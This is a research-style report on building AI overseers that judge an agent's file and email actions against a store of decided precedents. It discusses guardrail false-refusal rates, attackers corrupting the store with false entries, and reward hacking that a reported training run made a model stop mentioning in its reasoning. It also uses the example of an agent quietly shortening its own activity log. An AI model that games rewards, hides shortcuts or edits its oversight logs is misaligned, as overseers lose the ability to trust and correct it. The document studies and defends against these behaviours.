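Plain past requests modestly reduced both missed harmful requests and false refusals. With entries that covered only harm, the agent caught far more harmful requests, but its false refusals roughly doubled. Adding a space for the harmless side to each entry did not fix this, because the model had no real harmless case to base it on. Once it had one, false refusals returned to about their original level.

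The plain requests were a fairly weak form of precedent because they came with the guardrail's own verdicts and no reasons. In the AgentAuditor tests, relevant cases without their reasoning also helped little. A store of human decisions with good explanations might therefore close part of the gap.

When the developers instead removed one part at a time from the full system, the paired cases again mattered most. Without them, the agent's false refusal rate rose from 6.3% to 26.2%. Removing the relevance check lowered F1 by only 1.7 points for the chat model and 3.6 for the agent, and it cut the time per request from about 13–15 seconds to just over two. If every file operation has to wait for a verdict, an office might well prefer the faster version.

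The developers had written the chat model's harmless requests themselves, so they also tried two outside sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. Adding the store cut false refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on one set and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the other, while the guardrail's detection of plainly harmful prompts stayed at about 90%. These results are better evidence than the main test that paired entries reduce false refusals in general, although the guardrail still refused a third of the prompts in the second set, which is far too many for most uses.

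Training the guardrail on the same examples made it miss fewer harmful requests but refuse many unusual harmless ones. When a method was missing from its training data, the trained version let through 0.9% of harmful chat requests, compared with 12.7% for the updating store. But it refused 17.5–20.4% of the harmless chat requests and 94.1% of the harmless prompts in the harder outside set. An office that could send every refusal to a person might accept this, but the store would be more practical for an office without enough reviewers.

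### Deliberate corruption of the store

A store that learns from its users also gives an attacker a way to change the overseer's decisions. Membrane's developers tested this on chat requests by adding false entries, at a rate of up to 20%. When the attacker could influence only the feedback, false approvals of harm raised the share of harmful requests accepted from 2.1% to 2.5%, and false condemnations of harmless requests raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

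An attacker who could write directly to the store did more damage, raising false refusals to 32.1%, though the share of harmful requests accepted still never exceeded 2.5%. When the developers gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search, the false entries stopped appearing in the results and false refusals returned to 10.8%.

False entries made the overseer too strict much more easily than too lenient, as reversed labels did in Class-RAG. Both experiments used mostly clear examples of harm, which the underlying models had learned to refuse. False approvals did raise the approval rate for the borderline refund requests that Yao and colleagues studied, so the office's overseer might not resist them. Membrane also did not test an attacker who knew the guardrail's full instructions as well as its store.

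### When training the agent causes the shift

An overseer can also cause the shift if developers use its verdicts to train the agent. If the office rewards the agent whenever the overseer allows an action, training favours every kind of action the overseer allows, including those it allows by mistake. The stored cases show how the agent behaved before training, while the trained agent more and more often takes actions that the overseer wrongly allows.

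Research on *reward models* shows this effect. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this training continues. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a large reward model in place of people. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned to imitate its choices from 90,000 of those pairs.

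The experimenters then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the large reward model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

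Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the large model's score. Let s be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from where it began. Then

best-of-n: score = s(α − βs)

reinforcement learning: score = s(α − β log s).

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. For best-of-n, the score peaks at s = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. The researchers fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

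More labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the small reward models did little better than chance. That threshold does not apply directly to a store of precedents, because a current language model can judge many cases without any labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall even in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

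Newer work clarifies how much labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement and test it with between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons:

improvement ∝ √min(log M, K).

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the largest divergence that the developers allow. The smaller of log M and K limits the possible improvement. When log M is smaller, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible improvement by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results closely, but for the smallest reward model, using log M instead of the square root of log M worked almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape.

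The result also suggests that developers can safely optimise harder only if K grows in step with log M, so ten times as many labels justify increasing K by only about 2.3. Beyond that, they risk exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues used a large model's preferences instead of people's, and neither they nor Gao and colleagues tested an overseer with a store. But such an overseer is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment, based on a limited number of decisions, so an office that trains its agent on the overseer's verdicts should expect a similar problem.

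Training can also change what an agent reveals about its actions. Google gave an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the model's safety work, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its products, in which the training signal also acted on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning reward without doing the task as intended.

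Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both sets of figures describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore seems to have caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

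This was one small run, but the same effect would be serious for an overseer that learns the facts of a case from the agent's account. If the agent no longer mentions that it is shortening its activity log, the description will match harmless edits even better, and a factor for log edits will help only if the overseer can learn from another source that the file is a log. The office can reduce the risk by keeping the agent's reasoning out of the training signal and by having a program record which files each command changes.

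## Can the overseer tell that it has no good precedent?

A *case of first impression* raises a legal question that no earlier decision in the court's jurisdiction has settled. According to USLegal's *First Impression Law and Legal Definition*, the court then reasons from the circumstances of the case. It may also look at what courts elsewhere have decided. *Legal Research*, a university library guide, calls these decisions persuasive authority and advises lawyers who cite one to explain why the court should follow it.

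All of this depends on the court noticing when no precedent binds it. AgentAuditor has no step to check for this. An overseer needs some test for when to *abstain*, which means to leave the case undecided and pass it to a person or a fallback procedure.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a case is

The simplest test uses distance. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced a version that works with any embedding. For an overseer, the steps would be:

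1. Embed every stored case and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. For each stored case, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the store, where k might be 5.
3. Set a threshold that, for example, 95% of these distances fall below.
4. Measure the same distance for the target case, and flag the case as novel if the distance exceeds the threshold.

Using the fifth-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one stray precedent from making an unusual case look familiar. It also means the alarms continue after a reviewer's first decision about a new kind of action, because the next such case still has only one close neighbour.

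The office has no examples of novel cases, but it can set the threshold without them by choosing a rate of false alarms, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does. With the 95% threshold, the test will flag about 5% of ordinary cases.

For embeddings of length 1, distance follows directly from cosine similarity:

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity).

The request to email contracts to a client had a similarity of 0.55 to its closest precedent, so the distance was 0.95. The request to delete a colleague's old drafts had a similarity of 0.97 to the precedent about the user's own drafts, so the distance was only 0.24.

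A *trust score* also takes the proposed verdict into account. It divides the distance to the nearest precedent with a different decision by the distance to the nearest precedent with the same decision. The arguable deletion, of a shared folder with a backup, had a similarity of 0.93 to a blocked case and 0.81 to an allowed one, which correspond to distances of 0.37 and 0.62. If the overseer wants to block it, the trust score is 0.62/0.37, or about 1.6. A score near 1 would mean that the nearest precedents for the two decisions were about equally close, which is a reason to abstain even when the case is not novel.

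### Deciding only the safer cases

*Selective classification* ranks verdicts by how likely they are to be right and keeps only those above a threshold. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) traces the idea to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and colleagues. A stricter threshold usually lowers both the share of cases decided and the error rate among them. Researchers call the share decided "coverage", but it differs from a store's coverage because it counts the cases a system chose to decide, including those it got wrong.

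*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this with guardrails on unfamiliar data. The researchers ran three open guardrails on 13 datasets that included harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and ordinary prompts. They trained other models to predict from only the text and the guardrail's decision whether that decision was correct. Each time, they left one dataset out of the training and tested the predictions on it.

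When the guardrails decided every case, they were wrong in 33–44% of them. With the best predictors, they could keep 37.5–52.0% of their decisions at an error rate of 15%, but only 23.8–36.1% at 10%. At the lower rate, about two thirds to three quarters of the cases would have to be decided another way. These guardrails were fairly small, and a stronger one would probably keep more.

Choosing a threshold would also be harder in practice than in the test. Faulkner and colleagues read these figures off the results for the left-out datasets, but an office must choose its threshold before it knows the right answers. It could not rely on the predicted probabilities, because on average they differed from the actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. The predictions were useful for ranking decisions but not for estimating how many would be wrong.

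### Guarantees and the assumption behind them

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold in advance with a mathematical guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used it to limit false alarms in email screening. They first fixed the model that gives each email a suspicion score, then scored n emails known to be legitimate. A new email x with score s(x) gets the value

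p(x) = (1 + number of legitimate emails that scored s(x) or more) / (n + 1).

If the office does this with 999 harmless actions and four of them score at least as high as a new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new action is also harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so its p will be 0.005 or less at most 0.5% of the time. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if p is above 0.10 and block it if p is 0.005 or less. Emails in between go to an analyst, or to a specialist if p is 0.01 or less.

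The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed threats. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the method cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails the model caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the model used only ten different scores and no threshold between them came close to the target.

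A related method limits errors among the cases that a judge decides. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, applied it to language models that choose the better of two answers. For a target error rate α, a threshold is acceptable only if

Σ (Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1.

The sum runs over the labelled cases that the judge would decide at that threshold, and Eᵢ is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. With α = 0.1, each correct decision lowers the sum by 0.1 and each error raises it by 0.9. If the judge would decide 100 cases at a threshold, that threshold passes with nine errors but not with ten.

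On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, four judges were wrong 22–27% of the time when they decided every comparison. With a target error rate of 10%, they were wrong just under 10% of the time. The weakest judge then decided 25% of the comparisons and the others 50–54%. However, the calibration cases and the test cases were random halves of the same dataset.

That design satisfies the assumption behind these guarantees, *exchangeability*. Under this assumption, the calibration cases and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the two groups don't differ systematically. Distribution shift violates this assumption. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false alarm rate reached 2.1%, against a target of 1%.

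In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found a much larger failure. Many conformal methods return a *prediction set* of possible answers. An overseer's set would contain "allow", "block" or both, and the overseer should abstain when it contains both. Leong aimed for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. With Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, the sets contained it 89% of the time before the shift but only 17.5% of the time on reworded harmful prompts. Part of the drop came from the test's design, since all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the reworded ones counted as harmful. Still, the standard repair of giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones recovered only 1.5 percentage points.

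Better design can reduce such failures. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options under changes such as new topics or reworded options. They trained a risk score on several signs of uncertainty. They then tested thresholds from strict to lenient on separate labelled cases, stopping at the first that failed. With a 10% target, the error rate was too high in 3–5 of 27 tests, compared with 9–14 for standard conformal sets. No method can guarantee a target error rate under every shift.

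A guarantee can also hold and still be of little use. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), prediction sets for a judge that rated the coherence of summaries met their 90% target but contained about three of the five possible ratings on average. An overseer with only two verdicts would often have to abstain if its sets were equally vague.

The office might even break exchangeability by updating its store. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a model calibrated alone loses its guarantee once it reads other agents' answers, even though the questions stay the same. Yao and colleagues found that precedents also influence a model's verdicts, so the office should recalibrate its overseer after any large change to the store, as well as after changing the model.

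Monitoring the whole stream of cases can show when recalibration is due. In the *SHIFT-JEV* tests, comparing how often each verdict occurred recently with how often it usually occurs detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of correct answers. Detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed these changes. But ordinary variety can also set off a monitor. When Leong tested a monitor on harmless prompts from five sources instead of a single source, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The office should set its alarm using a realistic mix of its own work.

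### A familiar case with one decisive difference

The more dangerous case looks familiar but differs in a fact that reverses the verdict. Measuring its distance from familiar cases doesn't reveal the danger. Saeed and colleagues left distance out of their risk score partly for this reason. Some questions that closely resembled familiar ones got confident wrong answers, and some inputs far from the familiar ones were easy.

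The colleague's drafts are a case of this kind. At a distance of 0.24, they are closer to a precedent than many routine requests, so a threshold strict enough to flag them would also flag much of the office's ordinary work. A trust score would be misleading. If the nearest blocked case is 0.62 away, the score for allowing the deletion is about 2.5, which looks like strong support. The same problem affects Caputo's pairs of cases that differ only in the user's age, because changing one number in a long record barely changes its embedding.

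With a factor-based test, the overseer checks whether the precedents force any outcome. The decision to allow the deletion of the user's own drafts does not settle the new case, because the colleague's drafts add B2, other people's data. The decision to block the shared-folder deletion does not settle it either, because this time there is a backup. The overseer therefore has a definite reason to abstain, and it can tell a reviewer which two facts distinguish the new case from the precedents.

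The test also reveals conflicts between precedents. Di Florio and colleagues give an example in which one precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff and another forces a decision for the defendant. A search by embedding would return both as close matches without showing that they conflict.

However, a factor-based test often abstains when the store is small. Under the result model, the office's few precedents settle only eight of the 64 possible patterns, although those eight may include some of the most common requests. The test also cannot distinguish the edit to the activity log from the spelling correction. The office could have a language model list any facts in the record that no factor covers, but the model would still have to identify the log as relevant.

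### Which missing fact would settle the case?

Sometimes the overseer has a suitable precedent but does not know enough about the new case to apply it. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) worked out how to handle this under the result model in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*. They call a case *stable* if its status stays the same whatever the missing facts turn out to be. In an unstable case, a missing fact is *relevant* if learning it could help make the case stable.

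Their example comes from police work on fraudulent web shops. A new shop has six complaints against it and no trustmark (a seal from a certification company). An automatic search found no page of terms and conditions, though it may have missed one. Nobody has yet checked whether the advertised payment method is fake.

In an earlier case, police classified a shop as fraudulent because it had no trustmark, a fake payment method and two complaints, even though it had a terms page. If the new shop's payment method is fake, the precedent forces the same outcome, whether or not the shop has a terms page. If the method is real, no precedent settles the case. An analyst should therefore try to pay for something, and doesn't need to look for a terms page.

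The same reasoning applies to the file agent. In each row below, the agent proposes to permanently delete a shared folder that contains colleagues' documents, and it has not disclosed whose they are.

| What the overseer knows | What is missing | Possible results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no backup | Whether the user gave permission | Block either way | Block |
| The user gave permission | Whether a backup exists | Block without one, open with one | Check for a backup |
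| The user gave permission and a backup exists | Whether the deletion is part of the task | Open either way | Ask a reviewer to decide |

In the first row, the overseer does not need to know whether the user gave permission, which Anthropic's automated check often misjudged, because the shared-folder precedent blocked a deletion even though the user had authorised it. In the last row, more facts would not help, because the office has never decided whether a backup and one user's permission justify deleting colleagues' documents.

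A program can find these answers quickly. Six unknown facts with six possible values each give 46,656 possible versions of the case. Odekerken and colleagues prove that the program needs to check only two of them if each fact's values can be ordered from most to least favourable to allowing the action. One version gives every unknown fact the value that most favours allowing the action, and the other gives every unknown fact the value that most favours blocking it. If both versions have the same status, so does every version in between.

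The designers of the simplified version that the Dutch police use decided which facts a program could extract reliably and which it should treat as uncertain. An office would have to do the same, and a language model could easily undermine the method by stating a guess as a fact. The overseer can treat the answer as known if a program has checked the drive for a backup, but it should keep both possibilities open if a model has inferred permission from "clean up the folder".

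*Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) extends the approach to precedents that also have missing facts. It adds a check on whether a person can decide an unsettled case in a particular way without contradicting the stored precedents. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) applies a similar idea to written rules. When the rules don't yield a conclusion, the system shows the user which further information would most likely produce one.

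### How many cases would go to people?

Even a good novelty detector produces mostly false alarms if novel cases are rare. Suppose an overseer handles 10,000 cases a day and 1% of them are novel. The detector catches 90% of the novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Novel cases: 100, of which the detector catches 90 and misses 10.
- Ordinary cases: 9,900, of which the detector flags 495.
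- Cases sent to people: 90 + 495 = 585.

Only 15% of the flagged cases are novel. At two minutes each, reviewing all the flagged cases would take 19.5 hours a day, which is full-time work for two or three people. The table shows how the numbers change with two other hypothetical detectors.

| Share of novel cases caught | False alarm rate | Novel cases missed | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
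| 90% | 5% | 10 | 585 |
| 70% | 1% | 30 | 169 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 1,080 |

The false alarm rate has the largest effect on the workload, because it applies to nearly all cases. A stricter detector may still be the better choice if it leaves reviewers enough time to examine each case properly. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so sending a novel case to a tired reviewer may achieve little.

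The ten missed cases are also unlikely to be a random sample of the novel ones. A detector based on distance finds cases that look strange, so most of those it misses will be like the log edit. An office that tested its detector only on obviously new requests, such as the first emails, could measure a catch rate of 90% but catch a much smaller share of the cases that worry it most.

### Choosing a fallback

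The office also has to decide what happens to the 585 flagged cases. It could block them all, allow them all, ask a person or apply a written rule.

Suppose 30 of the flagged actions would do harm and the other 555 would not. Blocking them all prevents the 30 harmful actions but also interrupts 555 pieces of legitimate work. This is better than allowing them all if one harmful action does more damage than 18.5 needless interruptions (555/30). Permanently deleting colleagues' documents easily does that much damage, but an edit that the agent can reverse probably doesn't, so the office should not use one fallback for every type of action. Blocking can also do harm, for example by stopping an agent halfway through moving a set of files.

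Asking a person avoids most of these errors but makes the agent wait. The user is the right person to say what an instruction meant or whether a backup exists, but a reviewer should decide whether one user's permission is enough to delete other people's files, because the user has a stake in the answer.

Written rules give an immediate answer and take almost no effort to apply to each case. *LiSA*, for example, falls back on its base guardrail. A rule against disabling logs would help in the office even before the store held any case about disabled logs. But rules leave gaps too, and a case that is new to the store may also be one that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Precedents from another organisation could fill some gaps if the overseer treats them as courts treat persuasive authority, and gives a reason for following each one.

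A stronger model could also decide some of the cases before they reach a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a cheap judge model decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to more capable models. They tested this on human preferences between chatbot answers. On a subset where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, their method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases. However, the guarantee does not extend to cases from a new source, and a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Saeed and colleagues cite research in which cheap decision models and larger judges tended to fail on the same items.

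The office could reasonably hold flagged actions that are irreversible until a reviewer decides, and let reversible ones go ahead after saving a copy of each file. If it saves copies before every change, flagged or not, and keeps them where the agent cannot edit them, it can also recover from some cases the detector misses. Someone who later suspected that the agent had shortened its own log could compare the log with the saved copy.

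## How should the first precedents be chosen and decided?

An overseer can recognise an unfamiliar case only by comparing it with the cases it already has, so someone has to choose and decide the first ones. In AI alignment, the idea of deliberately building a collection of precedents goes back to *Case Repositories*, a 2023 proposal from a group at the University of Washington.

### The Case Repositories proposal

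Feng and colleagues proposed a process with four steps and began applying it to chatbots that receive legal questions:

1. **Collect seed cases.** The team gathered 33 questions from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and from legal practice.
2. **Ask experts what matters.** In small online workshops, 20 legal experts explained which facts would change the kind of answer a chatbot should give. The team called these facts *dimensions*.
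3. **Generate variations.** GPT-4 rewrote a seed case several times, changing one dimension each time.
4. **Ask the public to judge.** Each person rates five possible answers, which range from a refusal to specific advice. The ratings cover how appropriate each answer is and how likely it is to harm that person or others who ask the same question.

In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should include. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data. For the last question, GPT-4 wrote three versions of the case: the advertisers collect no data, they collect it for themselves, or they share it with the company.

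The experts in the workshops agreed more on the questions than on the answers, so the team came away with a good list of facts to record but few settled decisions to store. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 dimensions covering the user, the query, the AI system's abilities and the effects on people. Most of the experts thought a chatbot could give factual legal information, but some opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions, while others wanted them to do more.

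The public was supposed to make the decisions. The University of Washington team says on the project's website that the public ratings are a pilot study with results to follow, and that it is still working out what makes a good set of cases. Members of the team have since built tools for particular communities. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), community members voted on concrete cases, discussed them and then revised a written policy. For example, a class that bans AI for written responses to readings might reconsider the ban after discussing the case of a non-native speaker who uses AI to correct her grammar.

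### Typical cases or close calls?

An office might have thousands of undecided cases and time to decide only a hundred. One option is to decide typical ones. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar ads, has a language model review one from each group, and copies its decision to the rest. A few reviews then cover many ads, but an unusual ad gets the same decision as the ordinary ads in its group. AgentAuditor's clustering has a similar weakness.

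The alternative is to look for cases near the boundary between allowing and blocking. In *active learning*, a program selects cases for people to decide, a model learns from their decisions, and developers test the model before the next round. According to *Human Still Wins over LLM* (2023), the program can select for uncertainty (cases the model is unsure about) or diversity (cases that differ from one another).

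Google Research (2025) announced a method of this kind in August 2025. As the blogger joejoe1313 (2025) explains in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a language model first labels a large pool of cases. A program then groups similar cases and finds where the two labels overlap. Experts decide only these confusing cases, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. At best, the method needed one ten-thousandth of the usual training data, with no loss of performance. An overseer with a store of precedents could use the same cycle without retraining.

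Typical cases can make better first precedents than close calls. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) found that typical examples helped a classifier more when there were few labels, and unusual ones helped more when there were many. A classifier trained on few labels locates the boundary between classes poorly, so its uncertainty is a bad guide to which examples to label next.

An office that uses a modern language model can probably start deciding close cases sooner. The model would already flag an agent that deleted a colleague's folder while renaming photos, so a precedent confirming that this is wrong adds little. A close decision also determines the outcome for more combinations of factors than an obvious one does.

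The close calls should come from different kinds of request. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) compared ways of choosing training messages for a classifier with categories such as self-harm and medical advice. Choosing messages from many clusters spread the errors more evenly across the categories, with a standard deviation of 29.7, compared with 33.8 for random choice and 33.2 for taking the top-ranked messages. The difference is modest, but an office that ranked its cases only by uncertainty could easily end up with fifty cases about deletions and none about emails.

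A case that is hard for a model may still make a bad precedent. Feng and colleagues warn against cases that lack key details and cases whose outcome people don't much care about. If a record does not show whether a backup exists, reviewers need to find out before deciding. The most useful cases are those where the model's verdict varies but people who know the facts agree. The office could find candidates by running its overseer several times on each undecided case and sending reviewers the ones where the verdict changes.

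### What to store with each decision

A bare decision is the easiest precedent to store, but it gives little guidance where a policy has grey areas. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a system for checking advertisements, notes that yes-or-no labels don't convey the logic of a new policy, such as one against ads that exploit anxiety about people's bodies. AgentAuditor's results also suggest that a precedent helps much more when it includes reasoning.

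If a model writes the reasons, it matters whether it sees the correct label first. AgentAuditor gives its model the correct label and asks for a justification. Yang and colleagues instead have the model judge each image first, and keep its rationale only if its decision matches the human label. They found that this greatly reduced invented rationales. When the model gets an image wrong, it criticises its own description of the image, revises it and tries again.

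GPT-4o scored an F1 of 72.6 when it used precedents and 58.4 when it had all the policies in its prompt instead. This was with 16 labelled images for each of 11 policies, all from the same dataset as the test images. The gain varied widely. F1 rose from 27.3 to 74.3 on public health but fell slightly on sexual content, from 78.7 to 76.8.

This method has a serious drawback for an overseer because an image does not enter the store if the model still disagrees with the human label after its second attempt. The model most needs to learn from these human decisions, so a reviewer should write the reasons for them.

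A third option is to store a pair of similar cases with opposite outcomes, like the pairs that sharply reduced Membrane's false refusals. This takes more work, because people also have to find or write the second case and decide it.

Contrasting examples do not help in every format. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested ways of showing a language model what a group of people prefers. The model did best with examples of answers ranging from good to bad when people had rated actual answers, but with a single positive instruction when they had rated only descriptions of how a model might respond. An office could reasonably record a reason for every precedent and use contrasting pairs only where a small change to the case reverses the decision.

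### Who should decide?

The choice of judges affects which precedents go into the store. In the legal workshops, experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personalised answers from a chatbot. A panel of enthusiasts would probably have built a more permissive store than a panel of sceptics with the same legal training.

The University of Washington team argues that the people affected by an AI tool should help decide its precedents, because people are more likely to accept a decision they dislike if they consider the process legitimate. For a private tool, those people are the community that uses it. In the office, the panel should include both people who often ask the agent to delete things and people whose files it might delete.

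The workshops also offer a useful procedure, in which each expert first worked alone on a few cases for 10 to 15 minutes, and then the group discussed them for about half an hour. Cheong and colleagues report that the discussion made experts notice issues they had missed. Starting alone lets each person form a view before hearing the most confident speaker.

### What to do with disagreement

Some disagreement will remain. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, pairs of German-speaking annotators agreed on 56–69% of items about contested topics and on more than 90% of items about clear ones. An independent expert who had not seen their labels then judged 120 items, agreeing with the majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those on which the annotators were unanimous.

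A majority vote is a sensible way to decide a case, and a unanimous vote is a sign that others would probably decide it the same way. A unanimous decision can still be wrong, since the expert and the annotators could all overlook the same thing.

A store that keeps only the winning side loses this information. *Spica* keeps every person's rating and uses the ratings to measure how far a group agrees:

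stability = −(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here n is the number of people, rᵢ is one person's rating of a response, and r̄ is the average rating. Suppose the office counts a vote to block as 1 and a vote to allow as 0. If five reviewers all vote to block, stability is 0, the highest possible value. If they vote 3–2 to block, it is −0.24. If the office stored only the decisions, it would record "block" in both cases.

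*Spica* gives priority to examples with high stability, because they show what a group's members have in common. It also gives priority to examples where people rated some responses much higher than others, which suggests that they care about the choice. Chen and colleagues collected ratings from 544 people in four demographic groups and ran the final test with another 120. Compared with retrieval by similarity alone, the method raised ratings only slightly, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and by up to 0.16 points for some groups. Methods that ignored the groups generally did well enough when the aim was one answer for everybody.

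An overseer needs one outcome for each precedent, but the office should store the vote and the minority's reasons with it. Under the formal tests, a 3–2 decision is as binding as a unanimous one. The office could instead treat a split decision as advice and send similar cases to a reviewer until the panel has decided a few more of them.

A dissent can also reveal a factor missing from the office's list, as when four reviewers approve the edit to the agent's activity log and one objects. Dissents may be best kept out of the overseer's prompt at first, because a model could use one to justify whichever verdict it was already likely to give.

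### The use and risk of invented cases

Invented cases let people set precedents in advance, whereas real cases arrive slowly and the worst ones come to light only after they have done harm. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps online communities write instructions for a chatbot and test them on invented cases. The tool looks for three flaws that its designers named beforehand: ambiguous wording, wording that is too narrow, and unwanted effects on the community, such as discouraging people from joining in. For each flaw, one language-model step finds a suspicious phrase and a second invents a message that might expose the problem. After the chatbot replies, a third step checks whether the case shows the flaw.

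Ninety people rated these targeted cases higher, on average, than ordinary generated test cases for revealing ways to improve the instructions (4.1 against 3.5) and for exposing possible disagreements (3.9 against 3.2). These ratings are opinions of the cases and don't show whether the chatbots improved.

In a five-day trial, six communities on the chat service Discord saved 800 cases with votes on the chatbot's replies. The total was partly due to the trial's rules, which required people to propose or edit something every day and to vote on at least one case before saving an edit. Still, the trial shows that a small group can quickly collect many judgments when the tool presents concrete cases.

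The main risk is that invented cases will cover only situations that somebody has already thought of. The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?* gives an example from the legal workshops. Someone charged with drunk driving might have DACA status, a temporary protection from deportation for some people who came to the United States as children. A conviction could lead to deportation, which might completely change how the person should negotiate a plea. Nobody would expect a chatbot to ask about DACA in every drunk-driving case, and a model that generated cases by varying only the driver's age or the state would never produce one involving DACA.

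The office's log edit could be missed in a similar way. A model that varied the owner, the backup and the user's permission could write hundreds of deletion cases without mentioning a log. A search for unwanted effects, like the one in *Botender*, is more likely to find the log edit because it starts from what might go wrong instead of from a list of factors.

Invented cases can also be confusing, according to the project's website, and reviewers may fill in missing facts with their own guesses. The office should mark these cases as invented and have reviewers check each decision when the first real case of that kind arrives.

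### How Google responds to new advertising violations

Google's advertising business faces violations that nobody foresaw. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a system that retrieves examples, adds reasoning about them, and has a language model classify the new ad. They report that Google can begin enforcing its policies against a new pattern of violation in a few days ("O(1) days").

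A system that looks up stored examples can use the first few confirmed examples of a new violation immediately, which is a strong practical argument for this approach. Advertising platforms often have only a few such examples, and according to *ARGUS*, retraining a large model on so few may make it worse on older cases.

Li and colleagues also report that their system outperformed conventional models at both remembering known violations and generalising. But their abstract gives no accuracy figures or details of how much the new ads differed from the stored ones. The system's speed also cannot help until somebody notices the new pattern. According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, the company combines AI with human evaluation, and its AI may be modelled on human reviewers' decisions.

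### Five precedents for the file agent

Suppose the office has time to decide five more cases. Each case below would add something that its store of precedents lacks. The suggested decisions are plausible, but the office's reviewers would have to make the actual ones.

| Proposed action | Decision and reason | Why add it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a colleague's old drafts, as the user asked, with a backup | Block, because of B1 (irreversible) and B2 (other people's data) together | Forms a pair with the user's own drafts, which a reviewer let the agent delete |
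| Shorten the agent's activity log along with the user's files | Block, because people use the log to check the agent | Adds the missing factor, B4 |
| Shorten the user's own notes, as asked, with a backup | Allow, because the user authorised it | Stops the overseer from treating every request to shorten a file as suspicious |
| Permanently delete the user's old files after the instruction "clean up this folder", with a backup | Block, because the instruction did not clearly authorise permanent deletion | Shows how to interpret vague permission, a common source of error in Anthropic's automated check |
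| Email a client a contract that the client has signed | Allow, because the client is a party to the contract | Gives the store a typical case for a new tool |

The case of the colleague's drafts needs the most care because it has the same six factors as the case of the shared folder with a backup. Under the formal tests, one decision would settle both. Reviewers should consider the two cases together, and if they want different outcomes, they need another factor to explain the difference.

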